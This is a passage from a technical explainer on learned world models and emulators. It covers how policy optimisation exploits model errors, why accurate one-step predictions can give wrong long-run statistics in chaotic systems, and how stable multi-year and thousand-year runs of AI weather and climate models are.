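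A developer can also estimate the occupancy by running the new policy in a world model for as long as needed. As with the earlier bound e/(1 − ρ), the model's one-step error has to be small in the states the new policy visits, not only in the logged ones. If 0.1% of logged steps are in some region and the new policy spends half its time there, errors in that region count 500 times as much towards the average error under the new policy as towards the average over the logs.

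Optimising a policy inside the model makes this worse. Suppose only 1% of the logged steps show an idle robot in hasty mode, and the model wrongly predicts that such a robot starts work with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. Averaged over the logs, this adds only 0.008 to the one-step error. But under the model, the best policy is to be careful when working and hasty when idle, with the robot predicted to work 90% of the time. The real robot would work 50% of the time, less than if it were always careful. It would also be idle and hasty on half its steps, so the average one-step error would be 0.4, 50 times the error on the logs.

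The opposite mistake would do no harm here. If the model predicted that an idle robot in hasty mode never starts work, the optimiser would correctly avoid hasty mode. Optimisation therefore selects for errors that make a policy look better than it is. Even if a model's errors are pessimistic as often as optimistic, the policy that looks best will tend to depend on the optimistic ones.

Collecting new data with each new policy reduces the problem. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) alternate between running the current policy, retraining the model on the data, and improving the policy inside the model. They also train the model on its own predictions several steps ahead, so that it learns to handle the inputs it will receive in a rollout. They optimised policies over more than a hundred imagined steps and transferred them to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, without further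 training. They warn that policy learning can exploit model errors and that long rollouts compound them. The successful transfer is good evidence that the model is usable for rollouts of that length, but not that its stationary distribution is correct.

High reward after such training does not show that the model is accurate either, because the policy may have learned to avoid the places where the model is wrong. *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, therefore uses a policy trained beforehand and frozen. The policy acts in the real environment but receives only the model's predictions as observations. The score is the share of its normal reward that the policy still earns. In environments with randomness, the model receives the real observations at fixed intervals, because even a perfect model could not predict which of several possible futures will occur.

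### Validation scores that miss a collapse

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked for a test on logged data that could identify which world models are safe to use for control. Their task was LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft softly on a pad. They trained world models on 872 episodes flown by humans and saved each model every five epochs (passes through the data). A planner then used the saved models to choose actions by comparing imagined futures 25 steps long.

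In the main run, the planner's average return rose to 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the model's validation loss kept improving. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed. Two runs used the same data, settings and random seed but different types of graphics card, and only one collapsed. Among five runs compared directly, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had the highest return.

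The first two versions of the paper claimed to predict the collapse with a new diagnostic, which measures how much of the model's reward prediction depends on features of its internal state that future observations can reveal. The current version withdraws this claim. Within single runs, the diagnostic's correlation with return ranged from −0.71 to 0.79. A warning rule fixed in advance caught two collapses in later runs, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

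Smolyanskiy and Shock then tested 108 summaries of 27 offline measurements, and none passed a test that corrected for the number of candidates. The best summary, based on the error in predicted total reward, had an absolute correlation of 0.82 with one of the two measures of collapse over 17 runs. In 12 new runs, its correlations with the two measures were only −0.17 and −0.09, and the error shrank during training in 10 of those runs.

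The cause of the collapses is still unclear. The planner may have exploited model errors, but imagined states did not move further from the training data during training in any of the nine runs checked, healthy or collapsing. That check started before the lander touched the ground, so it could have missed errors during landing. All the models predicted crashes poorly, giving a reward of about −7 to −10 at 25 steps ahead for a crash whose true reward was −100. The models from healthy runs were equally poor at this, so it does not explain why the other runs collapsed.

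World models were still useful in this task. A policy trained entirely inside one of them scored 189.5 on average over 100 new episodes, about the same as a policy trained directly in the simulator with 65 times as much data. But finding a good model required running the planner in the real task. Choosing the best policy by its test score also inflated that score, to 217.5 on the episodes used for the choice.

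### What symmetry can guarantee

Symmetry can sometimes make up for missing data. A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. For example, rotating the starting position and the actions by 90 degrees rotates the predicted path by 90 degrees too. Wang (2026) uses this property in *Certified World Models* to certify predictions from starting states that are not in the training data.

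The certificate requires the real dynamics to have the same symmetry, and the transformation must preserve distances in the model's internal state. The prediction error from the transformed start then equals the error from the original start at every step. Only a few basic transformations need to be checked, because the result extends to all their combinations. In one of Wang's experiments, six basic transformations covered 64 combinations.

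The certificate guarantees only that the error is equal across situations related by a symmetry, so the error can still be large. If a model is wrong by 30 centimetres after 50 steps, it is wrong by the same amount in every rotated version of the situation. The certificate does not cover situations that no symmetry connects to the data, such as a higher speed or a heavier load.

Exact symmetry determines part of the stationary distribution. Suppose a robot moves around a square arena, and the arena, the model and the policy are all unchanged by 90-degree rotations. If the real system and the model each have a unique stationary distribution, then in both, the robot spends exactly 25% of its time in each quarter of the arena. Symmetry does not determine how much of that time it spends near the walls.

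If the model is only approximately equivariant, the guarantee weakens with time. Suppose transforming the start introduces a small mismatch ε in the model's internal state. In an expanding direction, where small differences grow by a factor of e^λ per step, the prediction errors from the two starts can differ by εe^(λT) after T steps. (The rate λ is a Lyapunov exponent.) The difference stays below a tolerance δ for about

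T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

steps. With λ = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 46 steps. Making the mismatch a thousand times smaller adds only 69 more. Wang constructs an example in which the difference grows at exactly this rate, so no certificate based only on the size of the mismatch can guarantee a longer horizon.

The other directions are less restrictive. If the model also introduces a new mismatch of 0.001 at every step, these mismatches add up to 0.1 after 100 steps in a direction that neither expands nor contracts. In a direction that contracts by a factor of ρ = exp(−0.1) per step, the bound e/(1 − ρ) with e = 0.001 limits the total to about 0.0105.

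The horizon formula also requires the right growth rate. Wang trained an equivariant network and an ordinary one on the same data from a chaotic system with 40 variables. The equivariant network reproduced the system's growth rates closely, while the ordinary one overestimated the fastest rate by a factor of about 3.4. Wang then used each network's rates to schedule a limited number of new observations for the same forecasting model. In the median run, forecasts exceeded the error tolerance on 10% of steps with the equivariant network's schedule and on 63% with the ordinary network's schedule, which used up the observations early.

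## Why accurate one-step predictions can give the wrong long-run statistics in chaotic systems

A system is chaotic if its states stay bounded but tiny differences between them grow exponentially in at least one direction. The standard example is Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of convection, which has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A typical run circles in one of two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other, and the sequence never settles into a repeating pattern.

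The Lyapunov exponents are the long-run average growth rates of tiny differences between runs, one for each dimension. Here they are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. In one time unit, a difference in the first direction grows by a factor of about 2.5, and one in the third shrinks by a factor of about two million. The zero exponent is for differences along the path, which neither grow nor shrink on average. Runs therefore collapse quickly onto a thin set, the attractor, and spread apart within it.

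### Statistics instead of trajectories

If an exact copy of the Lorenz equations starts with an error of 10⁻⁶ in its initial state, the error grows to about 1 after 15 time units. After that, the copy and the original are like two independent draws from the same distribution, so the mean squared distance between them is twice the variance. A model that always predicts the average state has a mean squared error equal to the variance, so over long horizons its trajectory error is lower than that of the correct equations.

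The statistics of long runs are much more reproducible than individual trajectories. Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, started about a billion runs of the Lorenz system from points in a small box. After 50 time units, the states of these runs had the same distribution on the attractor as the states along a single run of 100,000 time units. This distribution is the physical measure, the invariant measure whose averages match the long-run time averages from almost every starting point in a region of positive volume.

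The Lorenz system has infinitely many invariant measures besides the one that typical runs follow, because each of its infinitely many unstable periodic orbits has its own. Chandramoorthy and Wang compared three of these orbits with typical runs. The average of z was between 23.05 and 23.37 on the periodic orbits, close to the 23.67 on typical runs. But the average of exp(−z²/2), which depends on rare visits to low z, was at most 3 × 10⁻²² on the periodic orbits and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ on typical runs. A distribution can therefore be exactly stationary but differ from the one that typical runs produce, and comparing a single statistic can miss the difference.

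Researchers compare several long-run statistics of the model and the data. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) lists how closely they match in how often they visit each region, the power spectrum, and the Lyapunov exponents. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) adds the geometry of the attractor. The power spectrum and the exponents matter because two systems can spend the same share of time in each region but visit the regions in a different order.

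### An attractor without a density

The Lorenz equations shrink volume at the same exponential rate everywhere, 10 + 1 + 8/3, or about 13.7 per time unit. Any set of starting states therefore shrinks in volume by a factor of about 860,000 per time unit, and the attractor has zero volume. The physical measure lies entirely on the attractor, so it has no density in three dimensions.

The kernel Stein discrepancy is undefined for a distribution without a density, because such a distribution has no score. Adding noise to the states creates a density, but the test then applies to the blurred distribution. Total variation distance can be 1 even for two nearly identical attractors, but the Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can still measure how close they are.

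The generator test still applies, but the periodic orbits also pass it. The theorem about a zero KDS requires noise in every direction.

### How a tiny error can trap every run

A one-dimensional example shows how a very accurate model can have the wrong statistics. The tent map takes a state x between 0 and 2 to 2x if x is below 1, and to 4 − 2x otherwise. Small distances between states double at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. Typical runs spread evenly between 0 and 2.

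Suppose a learned model agrees with the tent map everywhere except within 0.001 of the fixed point 4/3, where it returns exactly 4/3. Its largest one-step error is 0.002, and its mean squared error is about 10⁻⁹. But a run that enters this window stays at 4/3, and a typical run enters after about 2,000 steps. The long-run average is then 1.33 instead of 1, and the Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is 0.56.

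A guarantee of small average one-step error does not rule out wrong long-run statistics. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2020), in *Echo State Networks trained by Tikhonov least squares are L²(μ) approximators*, prove such a guarantee for echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal weights and a trained linear output. Under certain conditions, a large enough network trained on enough data can make the mean squared error of its next-step prediction as small as desired. This error is averaged over the true invariant measure, so a mistake on a very small set of states barely affects it.

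The model's trap at 4/3 is much easier to see in the slope. The tent map's slope there is −2, which pushes nearby runs away, while the model's slope is 0, which draws them in.

### Matching Jacobians as well as values

In several dimensions, the Jacobian plays the role of the slope. It is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, tested whether learning it improves long-run statistics. They trained neural networks to represent the velocity in the Lorenz system, using 10,000 points along one run, spaced 0.01 time units apart. One group of networks minimised the squared error of the next state. The other minimised

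‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖dF̂(x) − dF(x)‖²,

where F is the true one-step map, F̂ is the model's, dF and dF̂ are their Jacobians, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain fully connected network) trained only on squared error predicted the velocity at 8,000 test points with an average relative error below 5%. But its run from a random start looked nothing like the Lorenz attractor. The table compares runs of 500 time units for three architectures. The last two columns give the size of the error in the vector of three Lyapunov exponents and in the average state.

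| Network | Training loss | Wasserstein distance | Error in exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | squared error | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| MLP | with Jacobians | 0.68 | 0.012 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | squared error | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| ResNet | with Jacobians | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| Fourier neural operator | squared error | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier neural operator | with Jacobians | 1.31 | 0.051 | 0.97 |

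Matching Jacobians helped every architecture, but the choice of architecture mattered too. The ResNet trained only on squared error came about as close to the true distribution as the Fourier operator trained with Jacobians. The ResNet's Lyapunov exponents were still badly wrong, so a reasonable distribution is not evidence of correct dynamics.

Almost all of the MLP's error in the Lyapunov exponents was in the negative one, which was −4.8 instead of −14.5, so the model's runs converged to the attractor too slowly. One likely reason is that the Lorenz attractor is nearly a surface, so states on it provide little information about how the velocity changes perpendicular to it. However, Park and colleagues report that including data from before runs reached the attractor did not fix the statistics.

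The pattern was similar in other systems. For the Rössler system, which also has three variables, the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.067. The model trained on squared error had 0.001, so it was barely chaotic, while the one trained with Jacobians had 0.061. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable waves, reduced here to 127 variables, the best model trained on squared error got 2 of the first 64 exponents within 10%, and the best model trained with Jacobians got more than half. In a four-variable system with a largest exponent of 4.00, squared error came closer, with 4.14 compared to 4.38 for Jacobian matching, but Jacobian matching was far better on the two negative exponents.

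Training on longer rollouts provides some of the same information as training on Jacobians, because how an early error grows depends on the Jacobians along the path. With 50-step rollouts, the Wasserstein distance on the Lorenz system was 1.42 for the MLP and 0.51 for the ResNet. Both distances are much smaller than with one-step training but larger than with Jacobian training. The negative Lyapunov exponent only reached about −10 or −11.

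Park and colleagues also tried a latent stochastic differential equation, which learns a noisy process in a hidden space. It matched the Lorenz distribution well when trained on 614,400 points, but not on 10,000. The match depended on the small amount of noise the model had learned. Without that noise, the largest Lyapunov exponent was −0.44, so the learned drift alone was not chaotic.

### Shadowing

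The theory behind these results relies on shadowing. A model run and a true run from the same initial state separate exponentially, but a true run from a different initial state may stay close to the model run forever.

Suppose the true map doubles every distance, and the model adds an error e₀ at the first step, e₁ at the second, and so on, none larger than e. Start the true system away from the model's starting state by

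e₀/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/8 + …

This offset is at most e. Doubling makes it grow at each step by just enough to absorb the next error, so the two runs never differ by more than e. In contracting directions, no offset needs to be chosen, because old errors shrink by themselves. The argument works for uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which every tiny difference splits into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, at rates bounded away from zero across the attractor. In continuous time, this condition does not apply to differences along the path.

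A model's statistics can be wrong even if its run always stays close to a true run. That true run, called the shadowing run, has a special starting point, chosen to cancel all the model's future errors. The physical measure gives the long-run statistics for almost every starting point, but this one may be an exception. Chandramoorthy and Wang show that shadowing runs can be atypical with probability one.

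In one example, the true system is a tent map with its peak at 1, and the model is a tilted tent map with its peak at 1 + s, slope 2/(1 + s) on the left and −2/(1 − s) on the right. For s = 0.1, a typical model run is to the left of the model's peak 55% of the time. The true run that shadows it is always on the same side of the true peak as the model run is of the model's peak, so it spends 55% of its time below 1, whereas a typical true run spends 50% there.

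The shadowing run is always atypical in this example, but the model's distribution is exactly right, because typical runs of the tilted map also spread evenly between 0 and 2 for every s. An atypical shadowing run is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the model has failed. The important quantity is the distance between the run's statistics and the physical measure.

Exceptional starting points can also be unavoidable on a computer. Each step of the tent map shifts the binary digits of the state one place to the left, sometimes flipping them. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 significant binary digits, so after roughly 55 steps none are left and the run stays at 0, even though every step is computed without rounding error.

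### When accurate Jacobians are enough

Closeness in both values and Jacobians is called C¹ closeness. Park and colleagues prove that C¹ accuracy gives accurate statistics, with high probability over the starting state, under three premises:

1. The true system is uniformly hyperbolic.
2. At every step of the model's own run, its next state and its Jacobian are both close to the true ones.
3. The long-run distribution of the shadowing run is within ε of the physical measure in Wasserstein distance.

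If the shadowing run stays within δ of the model's run, the model's long-run distribution is within ε + δ of the physical measure. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the model is close to the shadowing run by the first two premises, and the shadowing run is close to the physical measure by the third.

The Lorenz system does not satisfy the theorem's first premise, because its attractor contains an equilibrium at the origin. Most of the other systems in the experiments are not uniformly hyperbolic either, so the theorem's conclusion probably holds for more systems than its proof covers.

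The second premise requires more than a low training loss. In the trap example, the slope is wrong by 2 on just 0.1% of states, so its mean squared error is only 0.004, but the model's run ends up in exactly those states.

The third premise nearly assumes the conclusion. Since the two runs stay within δ of each other, the shadowing run has nearly the right statistics only if the model does. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how strongly the true system's physical measure responds to small smooth changes in the dynamics. Park and colleagues list the assumption of typical shadowing as a limitation, and it is hard to check from data alone.

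Park and colleagues also found a case where Jacobian matching fails. The "plucked" tent map, which Chandramoorthy and Wang designed, replaces each straight side of the tent with small steps. In the hardest version, the slopes alternate between about 1.1 and 10 in magnitude, although the map is never more than 0.05 from the ordinary tent. Its Lyapunov exponent is 0.32. Training on squared error gave 0.58, and adding Jacobian matching only lowered this to 0.50. Park and colleagues suggest atypical shadowing as a possible cause. The corners may also contribute, since a smooth network cannot reproduce sudden jumps in slope.

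### Jacobians from data

The Jacobian loss needs the true Jacobians, which are available when a network replaces a slow simulator but usually not when there are only measurements. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, Giraldo and Lee, 2026) estimates the same information from nearby data points. For each state in the data, the method takes its neighbours, about 5% of all points on average, and finds where they went next. Training then penalises the MMD between the neighbours' true later positions and the positions the model predicts. The method excludes the closest neighbours because measurement noise would obscure how they move apart.

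A model that moves probability correctly in every neighbourhood provably preserves the physical measure. The measure is therefore stationary for the model, but the proof does not show that the model's runs converge to it. In experiments on systems with three, four and six variables, the method produced much more accurate Jacobians than earlier methods that train on statistics, and its long-run statistics were competitive with theirs.

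Even a model with perfect Jacobians at the training states can differ from the true system between those states. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) addresses this with a randomised loss that, on average, also penalises errors in the second derivatives.

### Training on the invariant measure

Another remedy is to train on the long-run distribution directly. *DySLIM* (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds to the usual prediction loss a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the model's distribution and the true one. It estimates the model's distribution by running the model for a number of steps from states in the data. The prediction loss is still necessary because a model that left every state unchanged would also match the true distribution.

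On a turbulent two-dimensional flow with 4,096 state variables, the penalty reduced the average Wasserstein error at individual points from 0.162 to 0.056 with one-step training, and from 0.097 to 0.048 with training on gradually longer rollouts. The error hardly changed, from 0.046 to 0.045, with a third method that trains the model to correct its own earlier errors. With one-step training, the penalty made one measure of the energy spectrum worse. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, one-step training was too unstable to use even with the penalty.

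These improvements have been measured but not proved. An MMD of zero implies equal distributions if the kernel is suitable, but Schiff and colleagues assume that the model has an attractor and that rollouts are long enough to reach its long-run distribution. Training rollouts for the turbulent flow had at most ten steps. In the tent map with a trap, only about 0.6% of runs reach the trap within ten steps, and a batch of 128 states would probably not reveal this.

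*Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) instead divides the state space into cells and compares the share of time that model trajectories and observed trajectories spend in each cell. This also avoids penalising a model for diverging from an individual trajectory.

A model can match a system's stationary distribution and still have different dynamics. The tilted tent map with s = 0.8 has the same uniform distribution as the ordinary tent map, but its Lyapunov exponent is 0.33 instead of 0.69.

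### Models that cannot blow up

A developer can also build boundedness into the model. Besides the training penalty described earlier, Li and colleagues propose a safeguard applied after training. The model uses the network's prediction close to the origin and switches smoothly, far away, to a rule that multiplies the state by a constant below 1. This makes the model provably dissipative, so every run enters a bounded region and stays there.

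*Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024) learns the boundary of the region as well. It trains an energy function together with the dynamics and adds a final layer to correct any prediction that would violate an energy condition. This works like a drift condition that the network satisfies by construction, so a level set of the energy encloses the model's attractor. Without this layer, the model's trajectories blew up in finite time. *ECO* (2025) applies the same idea to learned operators.

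These papers prove boundedness but support their claims about the statistics only with experiments. Li and colleagues also prove that, for any finite number of steps, some neural operator can follow the true trajectories as closely as desired. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find this operator, and a longer run may require a different one.

### A theorem for the infinite future

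*Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* has the strongest theoretical result among these, covering recurrent networks and related models. It follows a distribution of starting states rather than a single run. It proves that the predicted distribution stays close to the true one at arbitrarily late times if the model is C¹ close to the true system and the true system is structurally stable and mixing. Mixing means that a smooth distribution of starting states converges to the long-run distribution, called the physical measure. Structural stability means that every C¹-close system has the same runs after a continuous change of coordinates. The final error depends on how far this change of coordinates moves the physical measure.

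The theorem also requires that g and its inverse never map a set of zero volume to one of positive volume, or an equivalent condition for the invariant measure. This excludes the kind of atypical shadowing seen in the tilted tent map, where g takes typical starting points of one map to exceptional starting points of the other whenever s is not 0. The tent map is not invertible, so the theorem would not cover it anyway, but the example suggests that the condition may often fail even when the model's statistics are good.

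The paper illustrates the result with an echo state network trained on the Lorenz system, which is not structurally stable. The test used 1,000 runs that started in one lobe of the attractor. After about 20 time units, the network's point predictions were as far from the true states as unrelated runs would be. The distance between the predicted and true distributions stopped growing after about 10 time units, at roughly a thirtieth of the initial distance between states in opposite lobes. The test lasted 60 time units, so it would miss rare failures.

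Some of the networks also had attractors that the Lorenz system lacks, either fixed points or cycles, and runs from some starting points ended there. In the well-trained network, runs that began on the Lorenz attractor did not leave it during the test. The theorem rules out such attractors for structurally stable systems when the model is accurate enough, but for the Lorenz system the evidence that runs will avoid them is only empirical.

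## Thousand-year runs of learned climate models

A climate emulator, a network that learns to imitate the atmosphere or the ocean, can have millions of variables, compared with three in the Lorenz model. Most of the evidence about its long-run statistics comes from running it.

Many emulators learn from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. A typical network receives the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid and learns to predict the same fields 6 hours later. It then runs on its own output, taking 1,460 steps to simulate a year and about 146,000 to simulate a century. With 50 fields on a 1-degree grid, each step produces 3.2 million numbers.

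Nobody can predict the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, so researchers compare statistics instead. These include global means and their trends, the seasonal cycle, year-to-year variation, and the frequency of extremes such as very heavy rain. Researchers also compare spatial power spectra, which measure how much of the variation occurs at each scale. Fields that are too smooth have too little power at small scales.

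A long run can be evidence that an emulator does not blow up, that its statistics match the climate in its training data, and that it responds correctly when the forcing changes. Forcing means the external influences on the system, such as sunlight, carbon dioxide and, for an emulator of the atmosphere alone, sea surface temperature. The first of these claims can be true without the second, and the first two can be true without the third.

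### Why there is no single distribution to verify

If the forcing changes with time, the transition kernel changes too, and the system may have no stationary distribution. Suppose the next state is ½X + F + Z, where F is the forcing and Z is noise with mean zero. If F is constant, the mean settles at 2F. If F alternates between 1 in summer and −1 in winter, the mean settles at ⅔ after each summer step and −⅔ after each winter step. No distribution is stationary, but each season's distribution repeats every year, so a verifier can test one distribution for each date. Pooling the whole year can hide errors, because a model with the seasons swapped has the same pooled distribution.

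Suppose F rises by 0.01 at every step. The mean then rises by 0.02 per step, staying 0.04 below the value at which it would settle under the current forcing, and the distribution never repeats. Two runs with the same noise still halve their distance at every step, so the influence of the starting state fades. All runs started in the distant past therefore share one distribution at each moment. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) describes the corresponding time-dependent set of states, called the pullback attractor. *Predicting Climate Change using Response Theory* (2015) defines the climate's response to forcing through the time-dependent distribution, which reduces to a single invariant measure when the forcing is constant. The theory is less settled for forcing that grows without limit. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) suggests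 that a related definition, which looks forward in time, works only for bounded forcing.

The real atmosphere provides only one sample of this distribution for each date, because each date occurs only once. For long tests, developers often repeat a single year of forcing. Each calendar date can then have a fixed distribution, but nobody has observed the climate it describes.

### How weather models fail within two years

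*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, May 2026) ran eight models for two years each, or 2,920 steps, and measured three kinds of failure. A model blows up when its global minimum or maximum starts to grow exponentially over a 30-day window. It loses seasonality when its departure from the average climate for that date becomes too large compared with ERA5's. It has excess small-scale energy when features shorter than 400 km have more power than in ERA5. The table gives the first day on which each failure affected any of up to nine variables.

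| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality | Excess small-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | 161 | none |
| SFNO | none | none | 142 |
| DLESyM | none | none | 14 |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 121 | none |
| GraphCast | 315 | 147 | 10 |
| AIFS | 21 | 496 | 15 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| FuXi | 2 | 70 | 5 |

Aurora lost seasonality only in temperature and humidity at an altitude of about 16 km, and DLESyM and SFNO had excess small-scale energy in only one variable.

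Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into a state that no longer changed with the seasons, probably because it does not receive the date as an input. Aurora and AIFS do receive the date, and when Lehmann and colleagues gave them the weather of 1 January with the date 1 June, their predictions moved to the June part of the seasonal cycle within days. A correct seasonal cycle is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how sunlight drives the weather.

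Aurora and SFNO also produced realistic weather when started from pure noise, and Aurora did so when started from a picture of a cat. This is some evidence that they converge to the same climate from different starts. The runs from noise did not all follow the same path, but in the atmosphere above the surface their spread was about a third of the spread in the training data.

### Resolution and spectral bias

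Climate emulators tend to be more stable than weather models. They also use coarser grids, typically 1 degree instead of 0.25, and sometimes longer time steps. This fits an earlier explanation of instability called spectral bias. Networks tend to learn large-scale patterns better than small-scale ones, and errors at small scales can then grow and spread to larger ones. Lehmann and colleagues saw this in GraphCast and AIFS, where excess energy appeared first at small scales.

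However, they found that a fine grid and a short step are not enough to cause instability. They trained a small version of Aurora on grids of 0.25 and 1.5 degrees, with steps of 6 and 24 hours. All four combinations ran for four years without blowing up and kept a seasonal cycle, although the fine-grid versions accumulated too much small-scale energy. SFNO also stayed stable with a finer internal grid, although other researchers had attributed its stability to the way it discards the finest scales internally. Resolution still affected accuracy, since the coarse grid with 24-hour steps gave the best seasonal cycle.

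Some other design choices mattered more for stability. The small Aurora blew up after 72 days when it was trained to predict the change over a step instead of the next state, though the same choice improved SFNO. Removing the skip connections, which pass information directly to later layers, raised the validation loss by only about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO, but surface temperature then lost its seasonality after as little as 8 days in Aurora and 78 in SFNO. These experiments cover only two architectures, but they are another case where short-term error is a poor guide to long-run behaviour.

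### Runs of 50 to 1,000 years

Several emulators have run for much longer. They differ in how they treat the sea surface, which matters because prescribed sea temperatures help keep the atmosphere from drifting.

| Model | Length | Sea surface temperature | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLESyM | 1,000 years | predicted by a second network | one |
| ACE2.5-ERA5 | 1,000 years | prescribed, repeats every year | one for each of four trained versions |
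| FCN3 with correction | 50 years | not an input | five |
| Stochastic interpolant | 100 years | prescribed, repeats every year | one |

**DLESyM** (Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation*) has separate networks for the atmosphere and the sea surface, trained on errors over only 24 hours and 8 days respectively. The atmosphere network advances four days over a fixed sea surface. The other network then updates the sea surface using the average wind, pressure and outgoing radiation from those days. In a 1,000-year run, or 730,000 steps of the atmosphere network, the global mean temperature drifted negligibly, and the last five years had the same seasonal cycle as the first five. Twelve 100-year runs from different starting months gave the same average climate. None of the runs included human-caused forcing.

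In *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (November 2026), McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues introduced ACE2.5-ERA5, an emulator that advances one day at a time and adds random noise inside the network. They ran it for 1,000 years with the average forcing of 1991–2020 repeated every year. The total water path, the amount of water in a column of air, had a trend below 0.05 mm per 1,000 years, or 0.2% of its mean. All four versions they trained, each with a different random seed, were stable.

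FourCastNet 3 (FCN3) is a weather model with a 0.25-degree grid that usually fails within a year. The thickness of a layer of air should match its temperature and humidity, since warm, moist air takes up more space. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch in 20 uncorrected FCN3 runs passed a fixed threshold at least 58 days before each failure. Their correction starts when the mismatch passes that threshold. From then on, it adjusts the layers at every step to reduce the mismatch, and it limits surface temperatures and high-altitude tropical winds when they leave ranges based on 2000–2015. All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, while none of the 40 uncorrected runs from the same starts did.

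Five other corrected runs lasted 50 years with no visible drift. These five were not repeated without the correction, so its effect over 50 years was not measured directly, although the 40 pairs make it very likely that the uncorrected runs would have failed. The five runs are evidence about the model and the correction together. This combination cannot follow a changing climate, because the correction relies on fixed ranges from 2000–2015 and FCN3 has no sea temperature input.

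A **stochastic interpolant** is a generative model that produces the next state by gradually transforming the current one while adding noise. Zhou, Wikner and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems*, trained one to imitate PlaSim, a simplified physical climate simulator. It ran for 100 simulated years (146,095 steps) without blowing up, as did three other generative models. Unlike the real atmosphere, PlaSim could supply a reference run of the same length under the same repeating forcing.

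### What a long stable run proves

A long stable run is evidence only about the initial conditions and weights tested, and it does not rule out rare failures. If an emulator has the same small chance of failing every year, one 1,000-year run without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one failure in 330 years. At that rate, 26% of 100-year runs would fail.

Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, started 90-year runs of DLESyM from 200 dates, using four newly trained sets of weights and one fewer atmospheric variable. About 14% of the runs became unstable. Runs with the original weights, started from the same dates as the failed runs, showed no instability in the first 100 years. If the failures came at a constant rate, that rate was about one per 600 years, and a single 1,000-year run would have had a 19% chance of showing none.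 The failures may instead have been concentrated in some of the four sets of weights. In either case, the original 1,000-year run did not show that a retrained version would be stable.

Whether a run stays stable can also depend on its initial state. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. In that test, only 22 of 37 runs were stable for 40 years.

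A proof of stability would cover every initial condition. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026) proves that its emulator satisfies a Foster–Lyapunov drift condition, and that this condition keeps it stable even under external forcing. However, the paper notes that stable rollouts and accurate stationary statistics do not guarantee physically meaningful behaviour.

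### Whether the statistics match

A run can stay finite and still have the wrong climate. Wang and colleagues say a run has blown up only when a value becomes infinite or undefined. By that definition, AIFS did not blow up in ten years, but by the tenth year its global mean surface temperature was more than 10 K below ERA5's.

Models can also remain stable by smoothing the weather too much. Wang and colleagues measured how much the pressure patterns of passing storms varied over two years. In the northern hemisphere, the variance was 93% of ERA5's for the corrected FCN3, 80% for SFNO and 69% for Aurora. Training on mean squared error is known to cause smoothing, because the best prediction under that loss is the average of all possible outcomes. ACE2-ERA5 was trained this way and retained only 36% of the power of rainfall at the smallest scales, while its successor, ACE2.5-ERA5, retains 86%.

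Year-to-year variation is harder to get right. McGibbon and colleagues ran three simulations from January 1940 to 2025 with observed sea temperatures, and ranked ERA5's global mean temperature for each year among the three simulated values. If the simulations varied realistically, ERA5 would have the highest of the four values in about a quarter of the years, but it did so more often. They conclude that the model produces too little variation between years, and especially too few very warm ones, though a slight cold bias could contribute to the same pattern. Yet the same model was well calibrated in weather forecasts, where the spread of its simulations matched their error to within 4% from the third day onwards.

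Results for extremes are mixed. Lehmann and colleagues found that Aurora, SFNO and DLESyM all produced plausible hot and cold events in 10-year runs, but none consistently matched their frequency in ERA5. In Zhou and colleagues' 100-year runs, the interpolant and two other models reproduced PlaSim's distributions, including rare values, while the fourth produced too few extremes. The models occasionally predicted negative rainfall. These distributions pool values from all places and dates, so they could hide errors in where or when the extremes happen.

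### Whether the model responds correctly to new forcing

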